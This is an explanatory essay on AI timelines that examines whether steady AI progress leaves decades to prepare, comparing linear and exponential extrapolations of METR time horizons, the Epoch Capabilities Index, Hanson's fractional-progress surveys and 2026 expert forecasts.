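# Does linear AI progress leave decades to prepare? Timelines and the assumptions of trend extrapolation

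## The claim that steady progress leaves decades

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Most debates center on advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do at a computer, including AI research. Plans depend on timelines. A regulator who expects advanced AI in 2060 has time to study the problem and train staff, while one who expects it in 2028 has to rely on existing laws and staff. Many forecasters get their dates by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it.

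Some people conclude that AI improves by steady steps, that many steps remain, and that society therefore has decades to prepare. In the 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI research had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, and that it had not noticeably sped up. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He wrote that at that pace, reaching human-level abilities would take at least another century. Hanson kept asking specialists the same question for five years, and their answers varied widely. The estimates were under 1% for computer-assisted training and 20% for natural language processing, while the reply for constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) was that machines had passed people two decades earlier.

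Hartmann (2023) later offered similar reassurance on different grounds. In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that everything that grows exponentially eventually runs into a limit. He listed five for AI: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slow pace of scientific experiment, and the unpredictability of the world. Because a single limit is enough to end exponential growth, he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected none of them to stop it. He inferred that AI is less dangerous than many fear and that people have "more time to adapt", which he would use to change laws and regulate the use of AI.

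Hartmann was arguing against a sudden leap from human-level AI to something vastly smarter. Much of the extra time he expects would therefore come after AI reaches human level, and he didn't say when that would be. His argument also depends heavily on his assumption that the ceiling is near the level of a very intelligent person who holds all human knowledge. Thomas Larsen, commenting under the post, agreed that growth would level off but expected this to happen far above human level. If Larsen is right, the limits would add almost no time before AI far surpasses people.

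### Five premises

Neither Hanson nor Hartmann makes the whole argument. Its strongest form grants that spending on chips and data has grown exponentially and that current models are very capable. It then needs five premises:

1. Capability grows by equal steps. Each year adds about as much as the year before, because inputs have to multiply just to buy a constant gain. Hartmann makes this point about training data.
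2. The milestone is many steps away. High scores on exams and coding tests cover only a small part of what advanced AI would have to do.
3. The pace will hold. Nothing will make the steps much larger or more frequent, and that includes the use of AI to do AI research.
4. Serious effects arrive only near the milestone. Until then AI is one more useful technology, and its harms stay within what existing institutions can handle.
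5. Institutions and safety researchers will use the interval. Legislatures will pass workable laws, and researchers will solve problems that they cannot solve today.

The size of the steps, the distance to the milestone and the pace of progress together give a date. Whether a distant date leaves any usable time depends on the last two premises. An AI system well short of the milestone could still do great damage in 2030, in which case the milestone's date would be irrelevant. Thirty years would also be no more useful than three if nobody used them to prepare.

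People with short timelines often agree that having years to prepare would be valuable. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very capable AI soon. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wrote that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of deliberate slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. He disagrees with the optimists about whether there will be enough time unless governments and companies create it.

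### Shapes of growth

"Steady" can describe several curves. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, so the doubling time is constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and levels off toward a ceiling. In the table, all four curves start at 1 and reach 2 after one period.

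| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential (multiply by 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| S-curve (ceiling at 20) | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 |

Suppose the milestone is at 16. The superexponential curve reaches it during the third period, the exponential at period 4, the S-curve shortly before period 6 and the straight line at period 15. With a ceiling of 15 instead of 20, the S-curve would never reach it. Anyone who saw the S-curve only between periods 3 and 5, where it rises by about 3.6 each period, would take it for a straight line.

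### Three measures of progress

Most current arguments about the shape of AI progress use one of three measures.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with mechanical scoring favor tidy problems over the messier work people do.

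The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks puts old and new models on the same scale, even when some tests are so hard that the old models fail every question and others are so easy that the new models answer everything correctly.

Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, is a base model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Base models are the raw text predictors that developers later turn into assistants. The measure doesn't test models on tasks or compare them with human workers, so a forecaster still has to work out what a given drop in loss means for what a model can do. OpenAI published its own record on this measure in November 2026 and proposed it as a gauge for pacing AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's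 newsletter issue *AI #196*.

### What forecasters expect in late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a long timeline from a broad group. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This standard is close to the one for advanced AI, with a price limit added.

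The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. People who quote these dates can easily leave out the assumption that it happens this century. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their even-odds date falls between those years. This estimate is rough because medians from two questions do not strictly combine.

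The AI Futures Project published very different dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a later post by Mowshowitz. The forecasts changed mainly because METR had estimated earlier in November that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace.

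So 2050 and 2027 are dates for different milestones. An AI system could outdo every human at AI research, where experiments run on computers and results come back quickly, and still be a poor hospital administrator. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute the link between the two. They expect outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, to delay the step from automated AI research to general superiority. For them, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is weak evidence about when that step will happen.

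The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter standard than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. They put the chance of this happening before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The panel's median expert gave only a one-in-four chance that AI would meet the easier standard by 2039, even assuming that it does so this century. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the panel answered half a year before METR's report, but most of it looks like disagreement.

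Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes warnings that near as outliers, since even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, the common view is that these are more likely a few years away than a few months.

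None of these dates has been stable. According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. When the institute's survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that the panel was underestimating the current pace of progress, though one fast result in software is weak evidence about 2050.

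The panel's answers also suggest that serious effects could come before the milestone. Asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to an impact on the scale of electricity, 24% to one on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one comparable with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 70% chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's, ten years before the same group's median date for AI that can outdo most professionals. A large impact need not be harmful, but someone with a long timeline can still expect institutions to be under heavy strain well before it ends.

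### Long timelines and straight lines

"Linear" and "slow" are independent claims, and people reach long timelines without assuming linear progress. A quantity that doubles every ten years and has ten doublings to go needs a century. Even with fast doublings, the target may be very far off, or the measure may never reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who used to forecast fully automated coding from METR's time horizons, conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out a different case for decades, made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who expect economic and social transformation to take that long largely because people and organizations absorb new technology slowly.

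Steady progress can also imply a short timeline. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method, which assumes a constant pace, to answers from different groups of researchers. Counting from 2020, the answers Hanson had collected from about 15 experts implied a median of 372 years to human-level AI, while those from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers implied 36 years. Within that survey, answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, and answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32. These results differ only because the researchers gave different estimates of how far they had already come. In the 2016 survey, 67% also said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. If so, even the shorter figures may be too long.

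The linear extrapolation with the earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues extended in a straight line the recent trend in AI systems' research taste, roughly the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Assuming that automation would add no further speed, they projected a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Their exponential extrapolation of a different measure, the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work, gave a later date of mid-2028.

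## How a trend is turned into a date

A straight-line forecast takes one division. The forecaster works out the distance that remains and divides it by the pace:

years left = (milestone − present level) / yearly gain

If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the forecaster counts the doublings that remain and multiplies by the time each one takes:

years left = doubling time × log2(milestone / present level)

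The log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. The log2 of 8, for instance, is 3.

The second formula is the first in a different unit. If a forecaster records the log2 of each measurement instead of the measurement itself, every doubling adds exactly 1, so an exponential curve becomes a straight line. The yearly gain is 1 divided by the doubling time in years. The distance left is log2(milestone) − log2(present level), which equals log2(milestone / present level). Dividing the distance by the gain gives the second formula. "Progress is linear" therefore means little without a stated unit, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit fit for the purpose.

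Besides a unit, both formulas need a milestone, a rate and a fitting window, which is the period of past data used to estimate the rate.

### From 27 hours to a working month

The formulas are easy to try on the time horizon because it is measured in hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. The two milestones used here are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

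Between March 2025 and November 2026 the horizon rose by 26 hours, or 1.3 hours a month. At that pace, it would take about 9 years to grow by the further 140 hours needed to reach a working month, and about 126 years to grow by the 1,973 hours needed to reach a working year. If the horizon keeps doubling instead, it would reach a working month, 6.2 times its present length, after 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months. It would reach a working year, 74 times its present length, after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. A model with a one-year horizon would therefore arrive in the autumn of 2028 on the doubling trend and in the 2150s on the linear one.

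These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because they come from different sets of tasks. A horizon is also an estimate that METR calculates from a model's results on a collection of software tasks, so it depends on which tasks are included (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing models shifted, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

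The table adds other fitting windows and a slower doubling time.

| Assumption | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, at the average pace since February 2019 (3.5 hours a year) | 40 years | 565 years |
| Linear, at the average pace since March 2025 (1.3 hours a month) | 9 years | 126 years |
| Linear, at the pace of the latest doubling (13.5 hours in 3.6 months) | 3 years | 44 years |
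| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |

The first row starts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose horizon was close to zero. The three linear rows differ more than tenfold, but they would agree if the horizon had grown by equal steps, because every window would then give the same pace. A straight line drawn in March 2025, after six years in which the horizon rose from nearly nothing to one hour, would have put 27 hours almost another 160 years away, but the horizon reached it in 20 months.

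Exponential forecasts depend on the window too, though less. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (a doubling time of 7.6 months) and about tenfold a year afterwards (3.6 months). Using METR's earlier estimate of 7 months would roughly double the waiting times. The method of calculation also matters. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months implies one doubling every 4.2 months, which would put a horizon of one working year 26 months away instead of 22.

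A forecaster who has to name a figure usually combines trends from different periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when the best measured model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. Recent growth seemed possibly faster, so the writer raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor and scored about 12 hours, and the writer decided that the forecast had been too low. By November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the forecast median, though the comparison is loose because METR had moved to new and harder tasks. The writer may have read too much into a single fast result.

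### Errors in the milestone and the starting point

The choice of milestone affects the date far more on a straight line than on an exponential curve. If advanced AI requires a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, instead of one, the extra factor of ten adds just one year at 3.6 months per doubling. If the horizon instead grows by 1.3 hours a month, the wait rises from 126 years to about 1,280. A forecaster who assumes equal steps therefore needs a much more precise milestone than one who assumes steady doublings. But if no finite horizon amounts to advanced AI, as Lifland and two colleagues thought possible, the exponential formula gives no date.

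An error in the present level also moves a linear date much more than an exponential one. Naam thinks METR's benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He cites internal company data in which models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the benchmark were 33 times the OpenAI figure. If the true horizon has always been 33 times shorter than METR's, the difference is about five doublings, and every exponential date comes a year and a half later. On a straight line, the yearly gain is also 33 times smaller, so a horizon of one working month goes from 9 years away to about 350.

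Naam acknowledges this, noting that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. He also disputes the growth rate, finding that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the more serious objection to a short exponential forecast, because the waiting time is proportional to the doubling time. If real-world horizons double once a year, they will take more than six years to reach a working year even if they start at 27 hours, and more than eleven if they start 33 times lower.

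The choice of curve matters just as much when forecasters extrapolate revenue. One forecaster assumed that AI would be able to automate remote work by the time the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue reached about $20 trillion a year. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown roughly linearly, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would take some 250 years. The forecaster considered constant percentage growth unrealistic, since growth rates tend to fall, and the linear result clearly too pessimistic. So even when a series has followed a straight line, a forecaster can have good reason not to extend that line to the milestone.

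### Measuring progress as a fraction of the way

Hanson's estimate of a century or more applies the linear formula to the fraction of the distance covered, as judged by people with at least twenty years in a subfield of AI, rather than to test scores. If they judge that their subfield covered a fraction f in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/f years and the remainder takes 20/f − 20. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and 5% leaves 380. AI Impacts, an organization that studies AI forecasting, counted from 2020, so an answer of 5% given in 2012 leaves 372 years, which is its median for Hanson's whole group.

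When the fraction is small, a slight error in it changes the projected date a lot. Few people could tell whether their field has come 5% or 10% of the way, yet the difference moves the date by two centuries. To make the answers more comparable, Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. He thought researchers could otherwise define their field in hindsight by whatever had gone well.

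Hanson also needed a rule for combining subfields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson thought human-level AI would probably require most subfields to reach that point, and so take longer. If it required all of them, the date would depend on the slowest. Aaron Dollar, who works on robotic grasping, told Hanson in 2014 that his area had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, which implies nearly 2,000 more years. Dollar also said that progress had noticeably sped up, which the formula ignores. AI Impacts could record views on the pace of progress from nine of the experts in Hanson's group. Four saw acceleration, three a constant pace and two a slowdown.

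### The computing power that 372 years implies

Critics on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, calculated how much computing power would grow during those centuries. In the two decades before Hanson began asking, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If a thousandfold increase produced the experts' 5%, then 372 years at the same pace contain 18.6 such increases, which multiply to a factor of about 10^56.

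The critics then made a more careful calculation. They assumed that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year, providing about 100,000 times as much money for the largest training run by the 2390s. They also assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 7.7 years, so a dollar would buy 10^48 times as much computation. Together, these changes would multiply the computation in the largest run by 10^53. OpenAI's GPT-3, which they took as the state of the art, used about 10^23 operations in training, so the future run would use 10^76.

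This is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human beings, and more than conventional computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. The critics knew that their extrapolation exceeded physical limits and intended it as a reductio. Since evolution produced intelligence with far less, they argued, a method that implies such a requirement must be flawed. The argument is somewhat weaker for shorter estimates. The 142 years implied by the most experienced researchers in the 2016 survey would mean a training run of 10^43 operations, which the critics called more arguable but still extremely high.

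They argued that the mistake is to measure progress by people's sense of how far a field has come, which probably rises slowly at first and quickly near the end, even if the inputs grow at a constant rate. Their main evidence is chimpanzees. A human's brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, and more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Yet most experts would probably judge an AI system with a chimpanzee's abilities to be much less than 90% of the way to human level.

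The linear formula can give very different dates for the same investment, depending on how progress is measured. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years. An investor who measures progress in dollars will multiply 217 by ten and expect the total to be about 2,170 years, which is nine times too long. Only 24 years remain. If the investor instead measures progress by the logarithm of wealth, a tenth of the way is $10, since $10 billion is ten tenfold increases from a dollar. The account reaches $10 after about 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right answer.

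If researchers with unlimited computers still wouldn't know how to build a human-level system, we couldn't infer how much computing the task requires from the amount that becomes available over 372 years. Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that new algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas that used to need too much computing power. He also seems to count time in economic growth more than in years. In one post he converts three centuries into twenty doublings of the world economy at fifteen years each, and adds that if the economy came to double every month, ten of those doublings would take ten months. On that reading, he does expect human-level AI to need an enormous growth in inputs, which is what the critics find absurd.

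### Hanson's case against asking for dates

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, while many AI researchers, when asked directly, gave forty or fifty years. He explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* why he trusted their dates less than his method.

Hanson said that researchers contradict themselves. When asked when most people will lose their jobs to machines, they gave dates about twice as far away as when asked when computers will be able to do almost everything. He attributed this to people thinking differently about distant and close things. When they consider "AI in general", they rely on a simple theory and forget the messy details, just as someone may be sure they will be happily married one day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers every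 obstacle that remains. He thought such researchers also see more clearly how many simplifications lie behind an impressive demonstration, such as the victories of the Go program AlphaGo.

The inconsistency Hanson describes is real, but his own method has it too. In the 2016 survey, the fractions reported by people with less than ten years in their subfield implied a median of 24 years from 2020, while those from people with ten years or more implied 86. Answers about narrow subfields implied 44 years, twelve more than answers about machine learning as a whole, although the whole field is unlikely to reach human level before a typical subfield does. When the same survey asked directly for the year with even odds of human-level machine intelligence, the median was 36 years from 2020, the same figure AI Impacts had derived from the fractions. Other wordings of the direct question did produce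 less consistent answers, as Hanson would expect. The longer estimates from experienced people could mean that they judge better, or equally that most of the progress was recent, in which case an average over a long career understates the current pace.

Hanson also argued that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive surprisingly early. If it depended on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a one-in-200 chance every year, which he agreed would be worth preparing for. But he believed that innovation consists mostly of many small advances. He pointed to citations of academic papers, where the few most-cited papers account for only a small share of the total, and to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. With enough small steps, he said, progress expected to take two centuries might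 take 10% more or less time, and a field that is only halfway there will almost certainly not finish in the next five years.

He said past progress is a guide only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and in 2019 he thought they had. He said AlphaGo was an unusually large advance, but no larger than others over seventy years of computing, and that earlier booms had impressed people just as much.

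His own records contain hints of the opposite. David Kelley, a big data expert, told him in 2015 that progress had sped up in the last two or three years. In 2016 Henry Kautz said the same about language over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said it about robotics. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over much of the field in those years. An average over two decades gives such a change very little weight.

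### The fractions in 2026

We can now compare the early estimates with what happened. In 2013 Claire Cardie gave Hanson an estimate of 20% for natural language processing, which at a constant pace would have become 33% by 2026. Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% for language would have become 15%. Today's models write, translate, summarize and answer questions so well that it is hard to think of an ordinary language task on which they fall far short of people. Even with a generous allowance for the work that remains, these forecasts were much too low.

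Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% progress in analogical reasoning over the twenty years to 2012. At that rate, the total would reach 8.5% by 2026. Her field used puzzles in which a string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Several years ago, one of Hanson's critics tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI language model, and it solved nine. That result is hard to reconcile with 8.5%, though it doesn't show that the field has reached its goal, because letter puzzles are only a small part of analogy.

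Other answers are harder to check. There is no agreed way to score progress in "knowledge representation", which Murray Shanahan put at 10%, and much of that field's original program became less important once models learned from text instead of hand-built databases. Timothy Meese's 5% for early human vision may have referred to understanding how people see rather than building machines that see. Robotic grasping is probably the best remaining case for slow progress, but even there, Dollar's rate of less than 1% in twenty years would mean only about half a percentage point of further progress since 2014.

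## Whether AI capability has units in which a trend can be straight

The time horizon curves steeply upward when plotted in hours but is close to straight when plotted in doublings. To decide which plot shows how fast AI is improving, a forecaster needs a unit in which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. People who build and study the main measures disagree about whether any of these measures has such a unit.

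### Three kinds of scale

Temperature is a useful comparison because it can be measured on three kinds of scale. Someone who can only sort bathwater into cold, warm and hot has an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. A Celsius thermometer has an interval scale, on which the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it the temperature rises from 283 to 293, or 3.5%.

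An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress is linear, or that it has sped up, requires an interval scale. Saying that it is exponential requires a ratio scale, because moving the zero point changes the ratios between scores. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step, but adding ten to each number gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which does not.

An ordinal scale only ranks models, so we can redraw a rising trend with any rising shape. If we label each level of capability with the date on which the best model first reached it, the frontier advances by one unit a year, whatever happened in AI. If we then replace each label with 2 raised to the power of that label, the frontier doubles every year. Both scales keep the models in the right order, so ordinal data can't rule out either.

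The same thing happens with less contrived units. In this invented example, the best score on a test rises over four years. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | Slowing |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | Linear |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 19 | Exponential |

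### How ECI and the time horizon get their units

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon come from nearly the same formula:

ECI: expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Time horizon: P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

| Part of the formula | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The model's expected score on a benchmark | The chance that the model completes a task |
| Ability | C, the model's ECI | log h, where h is the model's 50% time horizon |
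| Difficulty | D, the benchmark's difficulty | log t, where t is the time the task takes a skilled person |
| Steepness | α, one value for each benchmark | β, one value for each model |

The link function σ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Both measures use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match.

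Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope α with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

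In the time-horizon formula, β determines how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR reports a 50% horizon, h, and an 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

The shape of σ determines how large ECI's intervals are. Rearranged, the formula places a model with score p at (1/α) × log(p/(1 − p)) points above the benchmark's difficulty. On WeirdML, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as about 12.5 points. If Epoch had assumed a straight line between scores and capability, the first rise would count for about 1.5 times as much as the second. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) chose the S-curve for its simplicity in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. They assumed that a score rises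 roughly in proportion to capability except where the test is too easy or too hard, with a smooth transition at each end.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does dividing them all by some number and multiplying the slopes by the same number. In their paper, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. Epoch now sets these models at 150 and 130. GPT-5's score was 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the old scale and is 15% higher on the new one, but neither percentage means anything because ECI is at best an interval scale.

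Benchmark results cannot show whether ECI has the right intervals. If Epoch published 2^(ECI/5) instead, GPT-5 would be at 16 times the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than 20 points above it. With a formula rewritten to use ratios instead of differences, this version would predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark.

The time horizon depends less on σ, because METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, or estimating how long they would take, before it looks at any model's results. The link function only affects where a model's success curve crosses 50%. METR tried about ten other ways of drawing that curve, including several that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. At recent rates of progress, horizons grow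 by a factor of 1.5 in two or three months.

The logistic curve can still produce odd results. When METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length.

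Hours form a ratio scale, but they measure human working time on a particular set of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, a difference of five to seven doublings, when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. We also can't tell from hours whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable, and pretraining loss has the same limitation. Gregory Lewis, whose 2026 essay disputes all of these units, compares pretraining loss to reaction time in people. Reaction time has a true zero and correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as smart.

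### The same forecast in two units

The same AI progress can look linear on a chart of ECI and exponential on a chart of time horizons in hours. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. Anyone who accepts this conversion and extends the straight ECI line is therefore also forecasting exponential growth in the time horizon.

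The conversion rests on a fairly close fit. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Translated to today's scale, its slope is about 4.5 points per doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.8 months. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses the logarithm of the horizon because it makes progress approximately linear.

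A statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch tested the conversion in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, using Anthropic's own version of ECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. The consultant found an almost perfect straight-line relation between this score and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The consultant predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR later reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. The prediction was too high by a little less than one doubling, or three to four months of progress.

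This makes ECI an awkward unit for the argument that steady progress leaves decades to prepare. The index does rise in equal steps, but the steps are large. To get from today's 27-hour horizon to a working year, the frontier would have to gain about 31 points, which takes 27 months at 14 points a year. At that pace, even a horizon of a million working years would be only nine years away. Nobody knows whether the conversion holds anywhere near that far, and a horizon that long may not mean anything. Still, a straight ECI line doesn't by itself imply that decades remain. Someone who accepts the line but expects decades has to argue that the pace will fall, that the conversion will break down, or that advanced AI requires something that neither measure captures.

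### Lewis's case against both units

In August 2026, Lewis argued that the two charts are the same picture with a different vertical axis and that neither shows capability.

He started from the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Plotted over time, it looks much like the logarithm of the time horizon, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. This follows from METR's method. Every model attempts every task, so its total score almost determines its estimated ability, which is log h in METR's formula. On an earlier version of the task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and OpenAI's o3 66%. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3, so a gain of nine percentage points over most of a year could look misleadingly small to a reader who saw only the scores.

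Lewis then asked why equal steps in score should correspond to doublings of human time. He suggested that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. Psychologists find that human completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that more able people tend to be faster by a constant factor. METR's data look similar. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and a model with lognormal variation fits the times reasonably well. METR's engineers were also about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, though few people would call them ten times as capable.

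If Lewis is right, the exponential curve mainly describes how human working time relates to difficulty, and AI ability could be rising linearly. A task's length would also depend on whom METR hired, since a "two-hour task" might have taken different people one hour or four. This choice affects the level of the trend more than its pace. If every contractor had worked twice as fast, all horizons would be half as long but would double just as often.

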